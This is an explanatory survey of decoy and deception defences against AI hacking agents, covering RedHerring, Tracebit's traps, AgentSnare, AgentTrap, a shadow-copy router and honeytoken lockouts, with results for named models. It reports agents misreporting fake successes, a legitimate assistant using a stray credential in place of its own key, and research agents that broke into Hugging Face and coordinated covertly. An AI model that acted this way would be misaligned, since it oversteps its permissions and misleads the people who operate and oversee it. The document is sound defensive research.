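Zhang and colleagues tested RedHerring on 70 vulnerable versions of 33 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that searches open-source software for bugs. They inserted five decoys into each version. Five open-weight models searched the code with and without the decoys, for up to three hours or 300 rounds. A flaw counted as found only if the agent produced an input that crashed the program at a new place.

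RedHerring reduced the number of real flaws the models found by between 38.7% (GLM-5.3) and 60.4% (Qwen3.8-Flash). The models spent between 31% and 52% of their output on the decoys. As the budget explanation predicts, models that spent more on decoys had larger drops in the number of real flaws they found.

A further test supports that explanation. It replaced the decoys with harmless code behind a simple condition that could never be true. Qwen3.8-Flash spent more of its output on this code than on decoys with only a plausible chain or only a false link, but it missed fewer real flaws. Extra code alone did some harm, but the agent missed more flaws when the code also gave it something to test.

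The researchers then told Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys that looked vulnerable but could not be triggered. The model spent less effort on the decoys but still found 37.2% fewer real flaws than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also reduced the number of flaws it found in code without decoys, presumably because it treated real flaws as possible decoys. The 37.2% doesn't include that loss, so the decoys and the warning together had a larger effect. But decoys had hurt this model the most, and the others might have made better use of the warning.

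In a search of the smart-card software OpenSC, Qwen3.8-Flash detected the inserted files by step 10 of 300, partly from their names, and decided at step 15 to ignore them. But like GPT-4o with the looping files, it kept going back to a decoy it had recognised, including at steps 157 and 204. It finished with one real crash.

The rules of the test favoured RedHerring. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents use fuzzers or generate inputs by brute force. A real attacker could run a fuzzer alongside the agent, and the decoys would hardly affect it because no input can reach them. Chaff bugs, by contrast, do crash the program. The researchers also removed the code's version history. An attacker with a copy of a public project from before the decoys were added could compare the two versions and treat the additions with suspicion.

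RedHerring would be better suited to a company whose source code has leaked than to an established open-source project. The company can search its own clean copy for flaws, but the project's volunteers would have to search the version with decoys. The other drawbacks are modest. Inserting five decoys took 69 minutes on average, made the code 13.8% larger, and slowed the programs by less than 1%.

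Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of model, code version and condition only once. They left out the Claude and GPT models, which refused the task. All five models showed the reduction, so the overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between the models are less certain.

### Tracebit's nine traps

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) tests false leads against agents that have already entered a company's cloud account. It uses "context bomb" for a wider family of traps than the refusal strings Tracebit tested in July. Tracebit tried nine techniques, separately and all together, against seven models in 773 runs, or about ten runs for each model in each condition.

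Each agent started with a low-privilege account and had two hours to complete up to nine objectives, such as reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. The account contained ordinary decoys even in the baseline runs, which makes this comparison better than the one in July, which had no decoys in its baseline.

| All seven models | Ordinary decoys only | All nine traps added |
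|---|---:|---:|
| Mean objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs reaching at least one objective | 70/71 | 13/70 |
| Runs reaching one within five minutes | 41/71 | 0/70 |

With the traps, the mean number of objectives reached fell by 91% across all seven models. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, describes this average as a fall in attack success of "up to 91%", but the fall was complete for Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber. These four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs and in none of the 40 runs with the traps.

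Townsend also repeats Tracebit's finding that a successful attack became 23 times as expensive. For the six models with complete records, the cost of model usage per completed objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10. Most of this increase probably came from agents completing fewer objectives, since the average cost of a whole run was at most 3.9 times as high.

### The false penetration-test report

The most effective trap against the four weaker models was a fake report by professional security testers that described the company's real targets as decoys. When this report was the only trap, the four models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, so the other eight techniques could have added little against these models. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

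Heckel's appeals asked agents to stop, and almost all the agents carried on. The false report gives the agent a reason to think that continuing would set off an alarm, which a cautious attacker would want to avoid, without asking it to do anything. The Tularosa study found something similar in people, who made less progress when they merely knew that there might be decoys.

The false report could backfire because it lists the real targets. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, another edition of the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached objectives sooner with the false report than without it. An agent that didn't believe the report may have used it to find the targets. A firm would also have to make sure its own staff and AI assistants did not mistake a real database for a decoy.

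### Traps that waste time or invite a confession

Other techniques give the agent work that looks useful. One, staged encryption, leads it to spend time cracking encrypted material. GLM 5.3 took an average of 31.2 minutes to reach its first objective with this trap in place, compared with 4.0 minutes without it. It still reached an objective in all ten runs under each condition. The delay would help only if someone responded to the alarm within those extra 27 minutes.

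In one run, a decoy service gave GLM 825 pages made from the same six fragments. GLM recognised that the supply was effectively endless. In another test, GLM wrote that "the treadmill MUST end somewhere" when it faced a trap designed to keep it working on a web service's replies.

Average times can leave out the defender's best results. GPT-5.6 Cyber failed to reach any objective in six of its ten runs against the web-service trap, so its average time to a first objective covers only the other four. The share of runs that succeeded within five minutes is a better measure because it counts every run.

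Another lure, which Tracebit calls Grandstanding, is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions. This is closer to giving an order than the false report is, because the agent has to respond. Even if the agent goes on to complete its objectives, the defender could learn from the disclosure which accounts to shut down. Tracebit's comparison of the techniques covers objectives, time, cost and contact with decoys, but not how often agents disclosed anything.

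### GPT-6 Astra and the two-hour limit

The traps did much less to stop the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Claude Opus and GLM all reached an objective in every baseline run. With all nine traps, Astra still did so in eight of ten runs, Claude Opus in three and GLM in two.

Astra's average number of completed objectives fell from 2.4 to 1.1, and its average run lengthened from 9 minutes to 81. The model bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77 per run, or from about $2.30 to about $20 per objective. Twenty dollars would deter almost nobody who wanted a company's data, so the delay probably matters more than the added cost.

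The two-hour limit probably makes the traps look better at preventing break-ins than they are. An agent that would have escaped a false lead in the third hour counts as having failed. Real attackers can keep going for longer, as the Cairn agents did when they spent about 16 hours on one university's database. Attackers can also run several agents at once. If each Opus run had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But more agents would also touch more decoys, giving the defender more warnings.

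The results for individual models are uncertain because each comes from about ten runs. A model that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of 26%. Tracebit excluded refusals, provider blocks and technical failures, so it at least did not count a model's refusal to hack as a success for its traps.

Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, as it had in July's. In November, Tracebit said that its engineers try each new trap in a simulated company, see whether the attacker's score changes, and adjust the trap, drop it or build it into the product. A trap developed this way may work better in the simulation than on an unfamiliar network. Tracebit also said that while it was building the simulation, some agents recognised the fake cloud account, and others completed attacks that its scoring software missed. A missed attack makes a trap look more effective if it happens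 in a run with the trap, and less effective if it happens in a baseline run.

Tracebit itself reports that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its research to end up in models' training data. It plans to keep developing new traps as models improve. A company with a large test range could do that more easily than the bicycle firm's administrator, who would probably have to buy traps or copy ones that attackers had already seen.

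## Can an attacking agent be moved into a false environment?

A false lead can delay an agent without keeping it from the real target, as happened with GPT-6 Astra in Tracebit's tests. In 2026 three research groups built larger deceptions around web applications. AgentSnare gives the agent a false computer that grows as the agent explores it. AgentTrap answers attacks on a false web address with increasingly encouraging replies. Both leave the real application open to attack. The defence in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* instead sends a recognised attacker's requests to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the application.

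### CVE-Bench

AgentSnare and the Gingerbread House study both used *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a set of exercises that turns 40 real flaws in open-source web applications into tasks for attacking agents. Each flaw is a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Setting up each application and reproducing its exploit typically took 5 to 24 hours of work.

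An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a protected file, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. A grading program inside the target checks for these outcomes, so an agent gets no credit for claiming success. In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives the catalogue's description of the flaw. In the harder "zero-day" setting, it has to find the flaw itself.

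The best agents in the original study solved 13% of the tasks when given the description and five attempts at each. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26 of the 40 tasks (65%) without the description in the Gingerbread House study's undefended runs. Agents now succeed often enough that a defence has successful attacks to prevent.

### A false computer that grows

In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put a small program in front of each application to add signposts to the application's responses. The signposts advertise a maintenance login that needs no password, and they appear in places that penetration testers routinely check, such as hidden page comments. The application handles every request as before. An agent that uses the login arrives in ShadowOS, a false operating system.

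ShadowOS uses a small language model to invent files, accounts and services, and ordinary code to keep them consistent. It keeps a record of every fact it has shown, because a honeypot that generates each reply separately could show a different password when the agent reopens a file.

Suppose the agent opens a settings file that ShadowOS has not yet invented. The model M produces

(o, ΔW) = M(h, a, W, F, q),

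where o is a proposed reply and ΔW is the set of new facts needed to support it, such as a database address and an account. The model's inputs are h, the agent's history inside the decoy; a, the command it has just entered; W, the ledger; F, the discoveries that could plausibly come next; and q, a description of the real server. F stops the model from revealing too much at once. A settings file may contain a database password, for example, but not an unrelated way to become an administrator.

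The code then checks that the reply fits the command, that the new facts agree with the ledger, and that nothing reveals a real secret or breaks the rules of an operating system. If the proposal passes, the code adds the facts to the ledger and shows the agent the reply. Otherwise it shows an ordinary failure message. The code handles later commands about the same file without the model, and if the agent deletes the file, it stays deleted.

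### Training the decoy builder

Wang and colleagues estimate that using a leading commercial model to invent the decoys would cost $0.72 to $3.61 per attack. They instead trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

The training examples had to show which decoys keep an agent interested. Ordinary attack logs can't show how the same agent would have reacted to a different decoy, so the researchers simulated attacks, with one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the attacker and another as the decoy builder. The builder proposed three decoys for each of the attacker's commands, and the simulator sampled four possible next moves by the attacker for each valid decoy.

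The researchers kept the decoy that most often led the attacker to continue exploring. For example, if the attacker continued in all four samples after the first decoy, in three after the second and in one after the third, the simulation continued with the first. This produced 24,807 chosen decoys from 503 simulated attacks, none of which used CVE-Bench tasks. The researchers then trained the small model to produce them. In use, ShadowOS took about 0.16 seconds to answer a typical command, even with 32 attacks at once.

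### What AgentSnare achieved

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare on 15 randomly chosen CVE-Bench tasks with four attacking models, all running in PentestGPT. Each model had three attempts at each task and up to 200 tool calls per attempt. In the table, a task counts as exploited if any of the three attempts succeeded on the real application.

| Defence | Real exploits, out of 60 model-task pairs | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on decoy evidence |
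|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29 | – | – |
| 13 fixed tricks | 29 | – | – |
| Cowrie | 19 | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| HoneyLLMd | 13 | 28.4% | 71.4% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 49.9% | 89.5% |

Cowrie is the SSH honeypot that Palisade Research adapted, and HoneyLLMd generates its replies with a language model. Both were placed behind the same signposts as AgentSnare, so AgentSnare's better result must come from what the agents found after logging in. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 achieved 24 of the 29 exploits that succeeded without a defense. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3, rarely succeeded even then, so the test provides much less evidence about them.

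The ledger and the training both seem to help. In a separate test, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash exploited six of the 15 applications without a defence, none with AgentSnare, and three when the decoy builder was the untrained Qwen3-4B. When the builder was GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model, the attacker exploited one application with ShadowOS keeping the ledger and four without it. Each difference is only a few tasks, but the results suggest that a stronger model doesn't make up for inconsistent replies.

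AgentSnare also prevented every exploit by Rouxii, an agent designed to look for honeypots. This is weaker evidence than the main result because Rouxii had exploited only three of the 15 applications when they were undefended.

The real application remained open throughout, and the agents kept sending it requests. AgentSnare probably protected it partly by using up the 200 tool calls and partly by giving agents false proof that they had finished. An attacker that had more tool calls and checked the proof might return to the real application. Some agents may also never enter the decoy. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes two sessions in which a small model skipped every decoy beside a real leak and reached its objective in six requests.

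### AgentTrap's escalating replies

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a false endpoint beside a real one. An endpoint is an address where an application accepts requests. Normal use of the application never involves the false endpoint, but an agent can find it while exploring. A language model writes the false endpoint's replies, using the real application's current state to keep them plausible.

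The first replies hint only slightly at a flaw. If the agent keeps probing and refines its attack, the replies give stronger signs that the attack is working. Once the agent seems committed, the endpoint asks for an API key, the credential a program uses to access an online service. This is meant to make the agent find and hand over its own key, such as the one that pays for its language model.

The researchers tested eight agents, each with two models, on one application with a SQL injection flaw. They ran each combination three times against each defence, for 48 runs per defence. The published results for individual agents confirm the reported fall in attack success from 95.8% to 79.2%, or from 46 successful runs to 38. Attacks succeeded in 44 runs against a fixed deceptive reply, and in 43 against replies that escalated after three interactions regardless of the agent's behaviour.

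Most of the fall came from two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which went from 11 successes in 12 runs to five. The other six agents went from 35 successes in 36 runs to 33, so AgentTrap had almost no effect on them. CAI and PentestAgent were also the only agents that gave up their API keys, which they did in nine of the 48 runs overall.

Some models recognised the request as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. The agent Strix was safe because its tools run in an isolated environment that can't reach the key. A defender who obtains a key could ask the provider to cancel it, which might cut off the attacker's access to the model. But attackers also use stolen keys, so the captured key could belong to another victim.

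### Planning decoys from the source code

AgentSnare has to keep an agent engaged throughout the attack. Roh and colleagues designed their defence to move an agent away from the real application once the agent touches a single decoy.

Before any attack, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's code and settings and probes a test copy. Without being told about known flaws, it lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike and the type of attack it expects at each. A second Opus agent uses this list to plan false pages, endpoints and credentials, along with hints that lead to them. For the bicycle firm's shop, the list might include the search box, and the plan might include a false page for managing orders.

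Automatic checks reject plans that would interfere with the real application. For example, a decoy page can only use an address for which the application would otherwise return "not found". Planning typically cost between $2.00 and $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. The basic version of the defence makes no language model calls during an attack.

### Normal, suspect and confirmed

A router between the internet and the application assigns a state to each client (whoever is sending the requests). Every client starts as normal. The router marks a client as suspect if the client sends text that looks like an attack, or if five of its last 20 requests return "not found".

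The router confirms a client as an attacker if it opens a decoy, uses a false credential, or sends an attack to one of the places on the Opus agent's list. The router sends requests from normal and suspect clients to the real application. It sends a confirmed client's requests to the shadow copy, starting with the request that confirmed it, and never moves a client back.

The shadow copy has the same flaw as the original but its own storage and secret. Unlike a honey-patch, the router can move an attacker before the defender knows which flaw the attacker will use.

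A second version adds a language model, the responder, that places new decoys on the shadow copy during the attack. This version also has stricter rules for confirming clients, and it confirms any client to which the real application is about to send its secret.

### What happened to the real application

Roh and colleagues first tested Opus 4.8 on the 40 CVE-Bench tasks. They then ran ARTEX, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model, on the same tasks and on 20 new ones that had not been used to design the defence. The agents received a list of the eight possible outcomes but no description of the flaw.

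| Attacker and tasks | Outcome | No defence | Basic version | Version with responder |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | Real application compromised | 26/40 | 5/40 | 1/40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | Real application compromised | 20/40 | 0/40 | 0/40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | Exploit worked on either copy | 20/40 | 14/40 | 21/40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | Real application compromised | 15/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
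| ARTEX, new tasks | Exploit worked on either copy | 15/20 | 12/20 | 14/20 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 CVE-Bench tasks had a valid run with the basic version. Two tasks failed during setup, and in seven runs ARTEX used a prohibited web tool. None of those seven runs compromised the real application.

The zeros are still compatible with occasional break-ins. Without a defence, ARTEX had compromised 30 of the tasks with valid runs. It compromised none of those 30 with the defence in place, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the compromise rate with an upper end of 11.6%. The study also ran each task only once in each condition. Agents vary from run to run, so a second run could have had a different result on some tasks.

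The Opus results are less encouraging, because the conditions favoured the defence. Opus planned the defence, and the instructions for planning the decoys included observations of Opus attacking these same tasks. Even so, Opus compromised five real applications with the basic version in place. In four cases the grader verified the attack, and in the fifth the real secret reached Opus before the router had confirmed it. The responder version reduced this to one, but the difference could be due to chance.

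### Working exploits on the wrong copy

The decoys could have protected the real application in two ways. If they confused ARTEX so much that it never built a working exploit, few exploits would work on either copy. If ARTEX still built working exploits but sent them to the shadow copy, exploits would keep working, but on the shadow copy instead of the real application.

Roh and colleagues ran the grader on both copies, and the results mostly support the second explanation. With the basic version, ARTEX's exploits worked on 12 of the 20 new tasks, all on the shadow copy, compared with 15 without a defence. On CVE-Bench, they worked on 14 of 40 tasks, compared with 20 without a defence, but part of that gap comes from the nine tasks without a valid run.

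The decoys may also have prevented some exploits. Fifteen of the CVE-Bench tasks that ARTEX had compromised without a defence also had a valid run with the basic version. ARTEX's exploits worked on the shadow copy in ten of these tasks. The other five results could be due to the decoys or to ordinary variation between runs.

Unlike a patch, diversion leaves the attacker with an exploit that would also work on the real application. The defence therefore lasts only while the router recognises the attacker.

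Wang and colleagues concluded from AgentSnare's tests that fixed decoys can't hold advanced agents for long. Their 13 fixed tricks, adapted from CHeaT, Mantis and similar work, distracted agents for at most two actions each. The Gingerbread House results are consistent with this, because its router only needs a fixed decoy to hold an agent for a single request. This also meant that inventing decoys during the attack could add little more, since the responder starts only after confirmation, when the agent is already on the shadow copy.

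### False secrets in the attackers' reports

An attacker that ends up on the shadow copy may also give its operator false information. Roh and colleagues checked the agents' final results for planted secrets. ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine on 30 of the 120 tasks it attacked with decoys in place, across both versions of the defence. On 20 of those 30 tasks it had no working exploit, so the false result came entirely from a decoy.

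The software for checking the reports extracted only one value per run, and in 55 runs that value was a planted secret. In 18 of these it appeared only in the raw output of ARTEX's tools, and in seven ARTEX expressed doubt about it. ARTEX may also have reported other planted values that the software did not extract.

Recognising one decoy did not always make ARTEX suspicious of others. In five runs, it called one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine. In one of these runs, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password and concluded that it was fake when the login failed. It then reported a secret key from the same file as real.

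Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but this may not mean that it is a better judge of decoys. Both agents' instructions told them to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but Opus's also gave examples, such as leaked credentials and backup files, and asked it to list any decoys it saw. The researchers also collected the two agents' answers differently.

False secrets could waste an operator's time, but ARTEX users already have reason to check its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found that ARTEX's agents sometimes invent successes in real campaigns.

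### Before the router confirms an attacker

The real application is exposed until the router confirms the attacker. With the basic version, confirmation took a median of six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new tasks. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, requests containing attacks reached the real application before confirmation, seven in one run and four in the other, but none succeeded.

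Confirmation most often came from an attack on a place that the Opus agent had listed in advance. But the list included the code containing the flaw in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. When it didn't, the defence depended on ARTEX touching a decoy or attacking another listed place before it reached the flaw. Among the tasks that ARTEX had compromised without a defence, six had plans that missed the flaw, and in all six ARTEX touched a decoy or attacked another listed place first.

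One of the six was a closer call than the others. ARTEX opened a decoy 133 seconds into the attack, after sending 31,409 requests to an upload address that did not exist. All those requests went to the real application, because the router treats "not found" replies only as grounds for suspicion. If the address had existed and contained the flaw, ARTEX might have exploited it before opening the decoy.

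ARTEX therefore helped the defence by trying many things quickly. A more careful agent could identify the application, recall a known flaw in it and send one well-prepared exploit. If that flaw was not on the list, the router might not confirm the agent until after the break-in.

### Attackers that change address

In the experiments, the attacker and the simulated visitor reached the router through separate entry points, so the router never had to match requests to clients. On the internet, it would have to identify clients by something like a network address or a login session, and it would treat an attacker who changed theirs as a normal client again.

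Real attackers already change their network addresses. Microsoft says ARTEX users "can and do vary" theirs, according to Help Net Security. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes another framework, which changed addresses without an operator's help.

The shadow copy could even help such an attacker, which could develop an exploit there and then send it from a new address. If the exploit targeted a listed place and the router detected it as an attack, even the first request from the new address would go to the shadow copy. But if the flaw was missing from the list, as in 17 of the 39 plans, the exploit could reach the real application. Roh and colleagues did not test attackers that change address.

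### Would blocking work as well?

The study compared the shadow copy only with no defence. It did not test blocking, where the router returns an error to every confirmed client. Blocking would probably have prevented about as many compromises in these experiments, because before confirmation the real application would have received the same requests as it did with the shadow copy, and afterwards it would have received none from that client.

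A shadow copy may have two advantages over blocking later in the attack. A blocked agent can detect that it was stopped and may try again from another address, whereas a diverted agent may report success and leave. The defender can also find the flaw by watching the exploit work on the shadow copy. Neither advantage has been measured against blocking, and the shadow copy requires a second, isolated set of the application's servers.

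Blocking is also less harmful when the router mistakes a customer for an attacker. A customer who gets an error can call the bicycle firm, but a customer on the shadow copy could place an order that the firm never receives. The shadow honeypots of 2005 avoided this problem by completing legitimate requests. Roh and colleagues recommend that operators keep a way to release clients wrongly confirmed as attackers.

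## What do traps add once real weaknesses are fixed?

A shadow copy lets an attacker's exploit work where it can do no harm, while fixing the flaw stops the exploit from working at all. Most trials of decoys have compared them with an unprotected system, and the Gingerbread House study did not compare its shadow copy with simply blocking the attacker. Comparisons with an unprotected system show whether decoys are better than nothing, but not what they would add for a firm that already fixes the flaws it finds.

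Decoys could add prevention (the attacker fails to get what it came for), warning (the defender learns of the attack before serious damage) or delay (the attack takes longer). Only prevention helps by itself. If nobody at the bicycle firm responds to alarms at night, a warning at 3 a.m. doesn't protect the customer database, and a 20-minute delay only postpones its theft.

If a trial fixes a flaw and adds decoys at the same time, it can't show which change reduced the break-ins. It needs a hardened arm, which is a group of runs with the fix but no decoys. Let p₀ be the attacker's success rate on the original system, p_H the rate after hardening, and p_HD the rate after hardening with decoys added. Then

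p₀ − p_HD = (p₀ − p_H) + (p_H − p_HD),

where p₀ − p_H is the share of attacks that hardening prevented and p_H − p_HD is the further share that the decoys prevented.

### A leak, closed and then baited

*Optional Traps*, by Raditio Ghifiardi, an independent researcher in Jakarta, included a test condition in which the system was hardened. He built a mock records service that released its records to anyone with the right key, and a debugging page that leaked the key.

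His first test included the two sessions mentioned earlier, in which the agent skipped every decoy and used the open leak. The decoys included an abandoned internal interface and a false backup file containing a honeytoken. In a third session, which had no decoys, the same model also found the key but sent it to the wrong addresses until its three minutes ran out. The agent did better with decoys present, but with one session per condition, this is more likely because the model was erratic than because the decoys helped it.

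Ghifiardi then put the bait where the leak had been. He compared three versions of the service in 60 sessions, using an open-weight Qwen3.5 model small enough to run on his own machine. The agent's instructions specified which addresses to explore and where to request the records.

| Version | What the debugging page returned | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | The real key | 20/20 | 0/20 |
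| Hardened | "Not found" | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Hardened with deception | A honeytoken | 0/20 | 19/20 |

Hardening alone prevented every export, so adding deception could not reduce exports further. The fall from 20 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance. If the defence had no effect, the probability of all 20 matched pairs of sessions changing in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about two in a million. Without the hardened arm, the study would have seemed to show that a honeytoken stops every theft.

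But the agent's success rate of zero in the hardened arm was almost inevitable. The debugging page was the only planted weakness, and without it the agent could only guess at a key. Decoys can't lower a rate that is already zero, so the study could not have detected any extra protection from them, even if they can provide it.

Deception identified the attacking client and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions, which the hardened version could not do. In the other session, the agent read the honeytoken but submitted a different credential. The true rate could be from about 76% to 99%. The instructions probably raised the rate, because the agent did not have to find the bait itself.

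The study has one author, one imitation target and one planted flaw, and its models are far weaker than those behind the attacks of 2026. Ghifiardi finalized his procedure before the first measured session, but nobody outside the study checked it. He has published the software and logs, so others can repeat the test with stronger models.

### Flaws the defender has missed

Decoys might still stop attacks that exploit flaws the defender doesn't know about. A researcher could test this by planting two leaks in the records service and closing only one. Suppose the agent then exports the records through the open leak in 10 of 20 sessions. If putting a honeytoken in place of the closed leak got the agent cut off in some sessions before it found the open one, the number of exports would fall below 10 because of the decoy. Ghifiardi did not run this version of the experiment.

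Tracebit's October study comes closer, because it left real weaknesses open. The only decoys in its baseline runs were ordinary ones, and agents reached an objective in all but one of those runs, so an alarm evidently does very little to stop an agent if nobody acts on it. (A graphic in the study labels the baseline runs "without deception" and shows the attacker moving undetected, which contradicts the study's description of them.)

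The better argument for decoys against unknown flaws is that they give a warning whichever flaw the attacker uses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 began by attacking OpenAI's own systems in a new way that no existing patch would have stopped. In *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, Cox (2026) matches each of 11 steps in the incident with a decoy that his company, Tracebit, sells. For example, a unique honeytoken in every container (an isolated space for running a program) would show which container the agents had entered.

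That is plausible, but a comparison made after the event can't show that the agents would have touched the decoys. Cox admits that his company, as the vendor, would naturally think so. He also quotes Hugging Face's account of having to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the successful attack hidden among thousands of failed ones. A single reliable alarm would be most valuable in that situation.

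### Eight minutes' warning

In June 2026, Tracebit published its first benchmark of decoys against AI agents, which measured how early such alarms go off. Tracebit had a strong interest in the result, since it described attacking agents as "an existential threat" to a company like itself. Ten models attacked a live Amazon cloud account across 951 runs.

Brucato (2026) reports in *Webinar* that agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in compromise, a decoy raised the alarm before the agent's first critical action, with a median lead of eight minutes. Tracebit's later summary describes the 14 minutes as the average time the top models took to reach a critical action, so it is unclear which models and which moment the figure covers.

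The benchmark measured warning, and whether a warning prevents anything depends on the response. If L is the time between the alarm and the critical action, and R is the time the defender needs to respond, the share of attacks stopped in time is

P(L > R).

The median of L is eight minutes, so a defender who always needed eight minutes would be in time for only about half of these attacks.

A firm that mainly wants to keep its data private may have less time than that. Tracebit counted reading protected data as an objective in its October study. In more than half of the baseline runs, the agent reached its first objective within five minutes, so no decoy could have given eight minutes' warning.

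People have trouble responding so quickly. Hugging Face's monitoring did not mark the July alert as critical or call the on-call team, according to the account Cox quotes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes. If that takes five of the eight minutes, the responder has three left to understand and contain the attack.

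### From alarm to lockout

Software can respond much faster. On a small machine in Google's cloud, Ghifiardi connected a honeypot to the gateway in front of his records service. When a client logged in to the honeypot, a program removed the submitted password from the alert, signed the alert and sent it to the gateway. The gateway then refused all requests from that client for 15 minutes.

Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid key, so that only the alarm could stop it. The gateway refused the attacker's next request for the records at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests after the lockout. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds to lock the attacker out. Each time was measured only once, on a system without real traffic, but even a response ten times slower would take only about three seconds of an eight-minute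 lead.

An agent can take much longer to use the bait. In another test, several agents attacked the service together, and three of them used the honeytoken 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service first handed it out. The gateway cut each of the three off the first time it used the token and refused the 58 requests they made afterwards, while the other agents kept their access. No agent exported any records, but this is poor evidence that the trap prevented exports, because all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist.

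Cutting off one client also may not end the attack. An agent that has already stolen a second identity can switch to it, and agents that work together can carry on after one is cut off. The lockout stops the whole attack only if the gateway recognises every client the attacker controls.

### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

An AI agent that is a legitimate user may still touch a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent had legitimate work to do and the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page and chose the honeytoken over its own key. The gateway cut off access for five of the six agents in that test, including this one.

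One case can't show how often this would happen. In a later test, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the honeytoken and left it alone. The agent that took the bait ran on a very small model. A stronger one might follow its instructions better, but that isn't guaranteed. According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, the research models that broke into Hugging Face used exposed credentials to extend their access.

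Even a low rate of such mistakes could produce more false alarms than true ones. In the earlier example of one intruder in 10,000 sessions, decoys raised an average of 0.5 true alarms. If the firm's AI assistants ran 1,000 of those sessions and used a honeytoken in one out of every 100, they alone would cause ten false alarms.

One remedy is to keep decoys away from the places where assistants work, but Ghifiardi's first test suggests that an attacking agent may also ignore a decoy that is off its route. A false key in a settings file is good bait because anyone looking for access would read that file, but that includes an assistant trying to repair a broken connection.

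A defender can choose which action raises the alarm. Tracebit's decoy secrets raise it when anyone reads them, whereas Ghifiardi's gateway waited until a client used the false key. Waiting avoided a false alarm over a legitimate agent that only looked at the key, and it would do the same for an assistant that reads every file to make a backup. However, the warning comes later, and an attacker that copies the key without trying it raises no alarm.

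An alarm set off by the firm's own assistant is a false report of an intruder, but it may still be useful. An assistant that picks up a stray key and uses it instead of its own has a fault that the firm should correct. The firm can tell its assistants from intruders more easily if each assistant has its own identity, because the alarm then includes that identity.

### Which responses to automate

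Tracebit says its decoys' alarms have almost no false positives, so it recommends responding to them automatically. Its assumption is reasonable on a network used only by people and fixed scripts, but Ghifiardi's legitimate agent shows that a firm with AI assistants should check this before automating its response.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) is more cautious about automation. It advises firms to let AI models investigate alerts and collect evidence, but leave containment decisions to people. It also recommends deciding in advance who can authorise emergency steps such as blocking a network path. A firm could partly follow both sets of advice by authorising small, temporary steps in advance and leaving larger ones to a person.

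Ghifiardi's 15-minute lockout is a good example of a small step. If the client turns out to be the bicycle firm's stock-checking assistant, the firm loses 15 minutes of stock checks. The firm would lose sales if it took the order page offline, and replacing every key could break services unrelated to the alarm.

The lockout also gives a person time to investigate. If it works and the attacker has no other way in, it extends an eight-minute lead to 23 minutes. Ghifiardi's later gateway renews the lockout with each new alarm, so an attacker that returns and touches another decoy has to wait again.

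Locking out one client requires identifying it correctly. Most of Ghifiardi's tests identified clients by network address, and he warns that people who share an address could lose access together. An attacker on the same office network could touch a decoy on purpose to get its neighbours cut off. An attacker might also forge an alarm about another client, but the gateway rejected forged alarms and repeated copies of genuine ones, and it ignored any address that a client merely claimed to have.

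### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI publicly supported decoys in an August 2026 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, about the July breach. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) names the speakers as Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton. Cox quotes them as recommending honeytokens and deception to slow agents down, because an agent that finds a credential would have to consider whether using it would raise an alarm. CounterCraft's *Deception Made OpenAI’s List of Countermeasures. Here’s Why* (2026) gives almost the same words.

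Both accounts come from companies that sell decoys, but their agreement suggests that the quotation is accurate. OpenAI's speakers presented deception as an addition to hardening, whereas its written playbook for defenders covers only hardening. The playbook describes how to use AI agents to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and does not mention decoys.

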